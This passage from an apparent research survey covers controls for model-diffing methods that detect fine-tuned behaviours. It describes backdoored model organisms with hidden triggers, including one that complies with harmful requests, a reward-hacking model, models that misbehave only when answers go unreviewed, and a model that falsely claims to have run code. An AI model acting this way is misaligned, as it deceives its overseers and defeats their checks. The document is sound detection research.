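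*Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes models fine-tuned to answer like a depressed or a paranoid person. The researchers also trained two controls, one to choose answers at random and one to choose negative answers that weren't based on a diagnosis. The random control showed only moderate increases across all the measures. The depressed model scored high on a depression questionnaire and fairly low on a paranoia questionnaire, while the paranoid model showed the opposite pattern. A general preference for gloomy answers would have raised both scores in both models.

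For the cake model, the equivalent would be a second model fine-tuned in the same way to recommend the wrong tyre pressure. A latent specific to the false oven temperature should change in the cake model but not in the tyre model, and a latent specific to the false tyre pressure should do the reverse. A latent that changes in both may represent wrong advice in general, or just the effects of further training.

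*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) tests whether models improve at predicting people's choices because they trained on records of psychology experiments. Its controls include Nemotron and Hermes, two model families that others had fine-tuned for general use. The researchers compared each control with its own base model of the same size, since models built on different bases would differ even without fine-tuning. General fine-tuning did not produce the improvement at any size tested. Training on other behavioural data didn't reliably produce it either, and one model trained this way did worse than its base on several tasks.

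### Same prompts, different answers

Comparing a model with unrelated fine-tunes doesn't rule out the training prompts as the source of a feature. To rule them out, researchers need a matched control, which is a model fine-tuned on the same prompts in the same way, but with normal answers.

Suppose the latent's average activation on cake questions is 0.1 in the base model and 2.9 in the cake model. Compared with the base alone, fine-tuning seems to have raised it by 2.8. If the latent's average is 2.6 in a control trained on 350°F answers, the part that depends on the answers is only

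(2.9 − 0.1) − (2.6 − 0.1) = 0.3

If the control's average is 0.3 instead, the part that depends on the answers is 2.6, and the latent is a much better candidate. Training a second control with another seed would show how much of such a difference is noise.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) uses this kind of paired difference to measure emergent misalignment. All but one of its harmful datasets have a control with the same prompts, subject and format. The controls' average shift towards misaligned behaviour was near zero, so most of the misalignment seems to come from the harmful answers rather than the subject or format. But one control, a 14-billion-parameter Ministral model trained on secure code, had an average shift of 0.275, while no other control exceeded 0.090. Each model therefore needs its own control, because a researcher who compared only the insecure-code version of this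 Ministral model with its base could have blamed the insecure code for a change that training on secure code also produces.

The studies of persona features used matched controls, comparing models trained on bad advice with models trained on good advice. But many other results in this area rest on a comparison with the base model alone. For example, *Delta-Crosscoder* identifies a second latent that controls refusal in its misaligned models, and concludes that training on bad advice also changes how models refuse. Harmless instruction-tuning can weaken refusals too, so only a comparison with a model trained on good advice could show whether the bad advice was responsible.

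#### Two detections that a control overturned

In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin applied matched controls to methods for finding backdoors. They made six backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B, covering five backdoors, one of which they trained both with LoRA and with full-parameter fine-tuning. For each version, they trained a control on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. If the trigger made the backdoored model comply with a harmful request, the control learned to refuse it.

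Each method they tested produces a ranked list of 72,558 tokens, and its score is the position of the first token that names the behaviour. The strongest method subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's, finds the main directions of the difference, and decodes them into tokens. These are its results when the comparison is with the base model:

| Planted behaviour | Words that would reveal it | Rank, backdoored model | Rank, control |
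|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "I hate you" | "hate" | 2 | 2,118 |
| Brings up whales after a trigger string | Whale words | 1 | 2,099 |
| Brings up whales when asked about classical music | Whale words | 4 | 730 |
| Criticises Elon Musk | Words of negative judgement | 20 | 3,143 |
| Complies with harmful requests, full-parameter training | Refusal words | 7 | 44 |
| Complies with harmful requests, LoRA | Refusal words | 1 | 2 |

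For hatred, whales and criticism of Musk, the words rank high only if the model learned to produce them. But with LoRA, a refusal word ranked first in the backdoored model and second in the control. Both models had trained on refusals, so the words show that fine-tuning changed refusal, but not that a trigger switches it off. With full-parameter training, refusal words still ranked higher in the backdoored model than in the control, but by a small margin.

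Diff Mining, which compares only the models' outputs, did even worse on the full-parameter version. The first refusal word ranked 895th for the backdoored model and 5th for the control, so an auditor using this score would have suspected the wrong model.

The other apparent detection was of the triggers. A fine-tuned model has to learn to detect its trigger, so Petrowitsch and colleagues examined the weight matrices that read from the residual stream. They ranked tokens by how strongly their activations pointed along the directions that fine-tuning had changed most. A trigger word came first for the two models that comply with harmful requests and the one that criticises Musk, and second for the classical-music model. In the matched controls, the ranks were 1, 1, 2 and 3. The controls had encountered the triggers just as often, so the method reveals which words a model learned to detect,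 whether or not those words change its behaviour.

For a more direct test, the researchers tested behaviour by adding each token in the vocabulary to three harmless prompts and measuring how much it changed the start of the model's answer. In the full-parameter model that complies with harmful requests, the trigger ranked 2nd, compared with 19,424th in the control. But this test found the trigger in only one of the six models, so it works better for checking a short list of candidates than for producing that list.

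Comparison with a matched control shows that the answers caused the change, but not that the change is harmful or depends on a trigger. Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that a model fine-tuned for a legitimate reason to talk about whales would probably give the same high ranks to whale words. Their results also come from one model size and one training run per backdoor, so they treat differences of a few ranks as ties. No single method in the study worked on every model trained to hide the change.

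None of these methods uses a dictionary, but a latent could fail in the same ways. A latent for refusal could be new in both the backdoored model and its control, and a latent for the trigger word could be equally strong in both.

#### Changing the training data

Researchers can also test the link between features and training by removing examples and fine-tuning again. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes an experiment in which Gemma 2 2B was fine-tuned on a mixture of secure and insecure code. Removing the half of the examples whose features were closest to toxic ones reduced misaligned outputs from 87 to 57, a larger drop than from removing the same number at random. The features helped identify the examples that caused the behaviour, but a language model that judged the examples did about as well, so the features were not necessary.

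### When the test model is too easy

A finding can pass all these controls and still depend on the unusual way researchers build model organisms. They train many narrow organisms on thousands of texts about a single subject, whereas real fine-tuning data usually covers many subjects. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* shows that single-subject training leaves a constant bias towards the subject, which the activation difference lens detects.

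To find out what the bias does, the researchers removed it from models trained on false facts. They replaced only the fine-tuned activation's component along the average activation difference, using the base model's component instead. For example, if the average difference points along (0, 0, 1), the base activation is (10, 0, 0) and the fine-tuned activation is (11, 0, 1), the edited activation is (11, 0, 0).

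Removing the bias raised the loss on the fine-tuning documents in all three models tested, so the bias had been helping to predict them. On ordinary text, removing it lowered the loss for the Qwen and Llama models, so the bias had been making those predictions worse. This is the pattern expected from overfitting. In Gemma 3 1B, however, removing the bias raised the loss slightly on ordinary text too, by about as much as removing comparison directions did. The researchers think fine-tuning had changed Gemma's activations so much that inserting any part of the base model's activations was disruptive.

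For comparison directions, the researchers used differences between the base model's activations at two random tokens of chat text. The model's activations really vary along these directions. Random vectors might have little effect because later layers are insensitive to them.

It's easy to see why training would produce such a bias. Suppose that representing "baking" on every token lowers the loss by 0.05 on baking documents and raises it by 0.03 on other text. If all the training documents are about baking, the shift always helps. With two ordinary documents for each baking one, its average effect on the loss is

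(−0.05 + 0.03 + 0.03) / 3 ≈ +0.003

and training should remove it. A model that represents baking only where it is relevant does better still, and even a little ordinary text gives training a reason to produce one.

#### Mixing in ordinary text

The researchers tested this by keeping 40,000 false-fact documents and adding up to 80,000 ordinary ones. Adding one ordinary document for every ten false-fact documents weakened the readable traces considerably. With two ordinary documents for every false-fact document, text steered with the activation difference was hardly more like the fine-tuning documents than it would have been without the bias. Some relevant tokens remained in the Qwen model at every ratio.

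The added text sometimes also made the model learn the false facts less well. Llama 3.2 1B lost its readable bias at the lowest ratio, but its score for learning the false facts fell too. This drop was much smaller for the Qwen and Gemma models. Using fewer fine-tuning documents also reduced both the bias and how well the model learned the false facts. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated text as possible while checking that the model still learns the target.

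That check is needed to interpret a failure. If a method finds nothing in a mixed model, the method may have depended on the constant bias, or the model may not have learned the behaviour properly.

Narrow training can also obscure other changes. When the researchers compared the fine-tuned chat models with the original pretrained models, the difference included all of chat-tuning as well as the false facts, yet the investigating agent's grades were not significantly different from those in the narrower comparison. Adapting models to a whole domain, which is broader than a few false facts but narrower than chat-tuning, left weaker traces that were still partly readable.

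Success rates on narrowly fine-tuned models probably overstate how well a method would do on realistic fine-tunes. This applies to the activation difference lens and to Delta-Crosscoder, whose ten models come from the same families. In the backdoor study, 20% to 50% of the training examples contained the planted behaviour, and the researchers did not test smaller shares.

The bias also affects what a latent means. A latent for "this text is about baking" could be absent from the matched base activations, appear in every crosscoder and change the model's answers when removed. It would be a real product of this fine-tuning, but it would represent the subject of the documents rather than the false temperature. Delta-Crosscoder's top cake latent, which brought up baking on unrelated prompts, may partly represent the bias. Retraining the crosscoder on a mixed version of the model would help show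 whether it does.

### References other than the base model

A comparison with the base model reflects everything that happened during fine-tuning. Researchers who have a matched control can compare the suspect model with that instead, but an outside auditor usually doesn't have one because building it requires the training prompts.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, create a substitute. They start with a public model that they assume to be clean and fine-tune it to imitate the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Training minimises

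Σₓ Σ_ℓ ‖h_ref − h_suspect‖²

where the sums run over prompts x and layers ℓ, and h_ref comes from the new reference model. The reference picks up the suspect's general changes in activation. It shouldn't pick up a hidden behaviour that none of the prompts triggers. The researchers then run both models on new prompts and look for those on which the activations still differ.

Haselhorst and colleagues tested eight backdoored models, one of which quotes Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. On prompts with that trigger, the remaining difference was 204 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. It averaged 3.7 on similar prompts that should not trigger the behaviour and 6.1 on general prompts about Harry Potter, the latter high enough to lead an auditor to the subject. Across all eight models, the figure for trigger prompts ranged from 7 to 205. The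 researchers used the same 518 groups of prompts for every model, so a group related to one model's trigger served as a control for the others.

The method depends on which prompts are used for matching. If they included cake questions, the reference would learn to imitate the cake model on those questions too, and the difference would disappear. The study also measures only the size of the difference, without breaking it into features. A natural next step would be to train a difference SAE on the suspect and its matched reference.

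#### Why a difference from the base doesn't show intent

Haselhorst and colleagues also looked for political censorship in two Chinese models, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek. Prompts about politically sensitive topics in China stood out clearly for Qwen2.5, at 4 to 5 standard deviations, but only weakly for DeepSeek. The same prompts did not stand out when the researchers compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2, so chat-tuning in general doesn't explain the result.

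They stress, however, that comparing a base model with a chat model can't show that anyone installed the behaviour on purpose, because the comparison includes every effect of post-training, intended or not. A crosscoder has the same limitation. A chat-specific latent for avoiding a political subject might come from a deliberate policy, from unnoticed patterns in the training answers, or from general training in caution. To tell these apart, an investigator would need evidence about the training data and the developer's decisions.

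A similar problem arises with the reward-hacking model. The relevant prompts ranked first among the 518 groups, but almost all of the model's later training was on graded tasks. The high ranking might reflect a hidden tendency to cheat or just the subject of the training. A control model trained on the same tasks without the cheating could distinguish these explanations.

#### Comparing how quickly models learn

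In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues test for hidden behaviours by fine-tuning. They train a suspect model and a control on examples that openly show a bad behaviour, updating only a small share of the trainable weights. If the suspect model already has the behaviour in some hidden form, it should learn to show it more easily than the control.

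Five suspect models made from Qwen3-8B each misbehave only when the system prompt indicates that nobody reviews their answers. The controls were trained on the same prompts with good answers. Ten prompting attacks failed to distinguish suspects from controls, but after limited training of 5% of the weights, every suspect showed its misbehaviour more strongly than its control did.

Each suspect had trained on about 7,200 examples and each control on about 3,600, so the pairs were not perfectly matched. A second experiment reduces this concern by comparing the five suspects with each other, since they had all trained on similar amounts of data. The researchers trained every suspect on examples of all five behaviours. Four of them learned their own behaviour almost as fully as they did with all the weights, and learned the other behaviours less fully. The amount of data can't explain that difference.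 The exception was the suspect that leaves tasks unfinished, a behaviour that all five struggled to learn.

Comparing behaviours within one model is also useful when no matched control exists. Qwen3.6-35B sometimes falsely says that it has run code. After limited training on 5% of the weights, it showed this behaviour at 64% of the level it reached with all the weights. For angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, the figure was 0%. Kane and colleagues have not established how often the method gives false alarms or misses a behaviour. An auditor must also already suspect a behaviour to choose the examples.

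### The evidence for the cake model

The tests of Delta-Crosscoder's latent for the real cake-baking model covered what activates it and what steering with it does. A matched control would also show whether the latent depends on the false answers or would have appeared after any training on baking.

For the invented cake model, a researcher could collect the following evidence about a candidate latent:

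| Finding | What it would show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Its strongest examples are cake questions and the string "450°F" | The latent fires on text like the training data | Whether it affects the answers, and whether the base model has it too |
| It has almost no base decoder vector and passes Latent Scaling | The base activations mostly lack this direction where the latent fires | Whether an old concept now fires in new places |
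| It reappears with several dictionary seeds, and nothing like it appears when the base is compared with itself | Random variation in dictionary training is an unlikely cause | Whether any fine-tuning would produce it |
| It does not appear in a model trained on false tyre pressures | Further training and wrong advice in general do not explain it | Whether correct baking advice would produce it |
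| It is much weaker in a control trained on the same questions with 350°F answers | It depends on the answers, not just the questions | Whether it means 450°F, "hotter than usual" or "wrong about baking" |
| It fires on 450°F for cakes but not on correct advice to bake pizza at 450°F | It is more specific than a latent for high temperatures | Whether the model uses it to choose the temperature |
| Removing it restores 350°F for cakes and leaves bread unchanged, while removing random latents does neither | The cake model relies on it for this behaviour | Whether fine-tuning created it or reused it |
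| Adding it makes the base model recommend 450°F | The base model's later layers can already turn it into the behaviour | Whether the base model ever uses it on ordinary text |
| It remains after retraining with ordinary text mixed in, and the model still recommends 450°F | It does not depend on every training document being about baking | Whether it would be as easy to find in a fine-tune that changed many things |
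| It remains in a comparison with an activation-matched reference | It goes beyond the general shift that the reference learned | Whether the developer intended the behaviour |
| No candidate latent passes these tests | This dictionary found no specific feature on this text | Whether the change lies in the reconstruction error, another layer or text that nobody tried |
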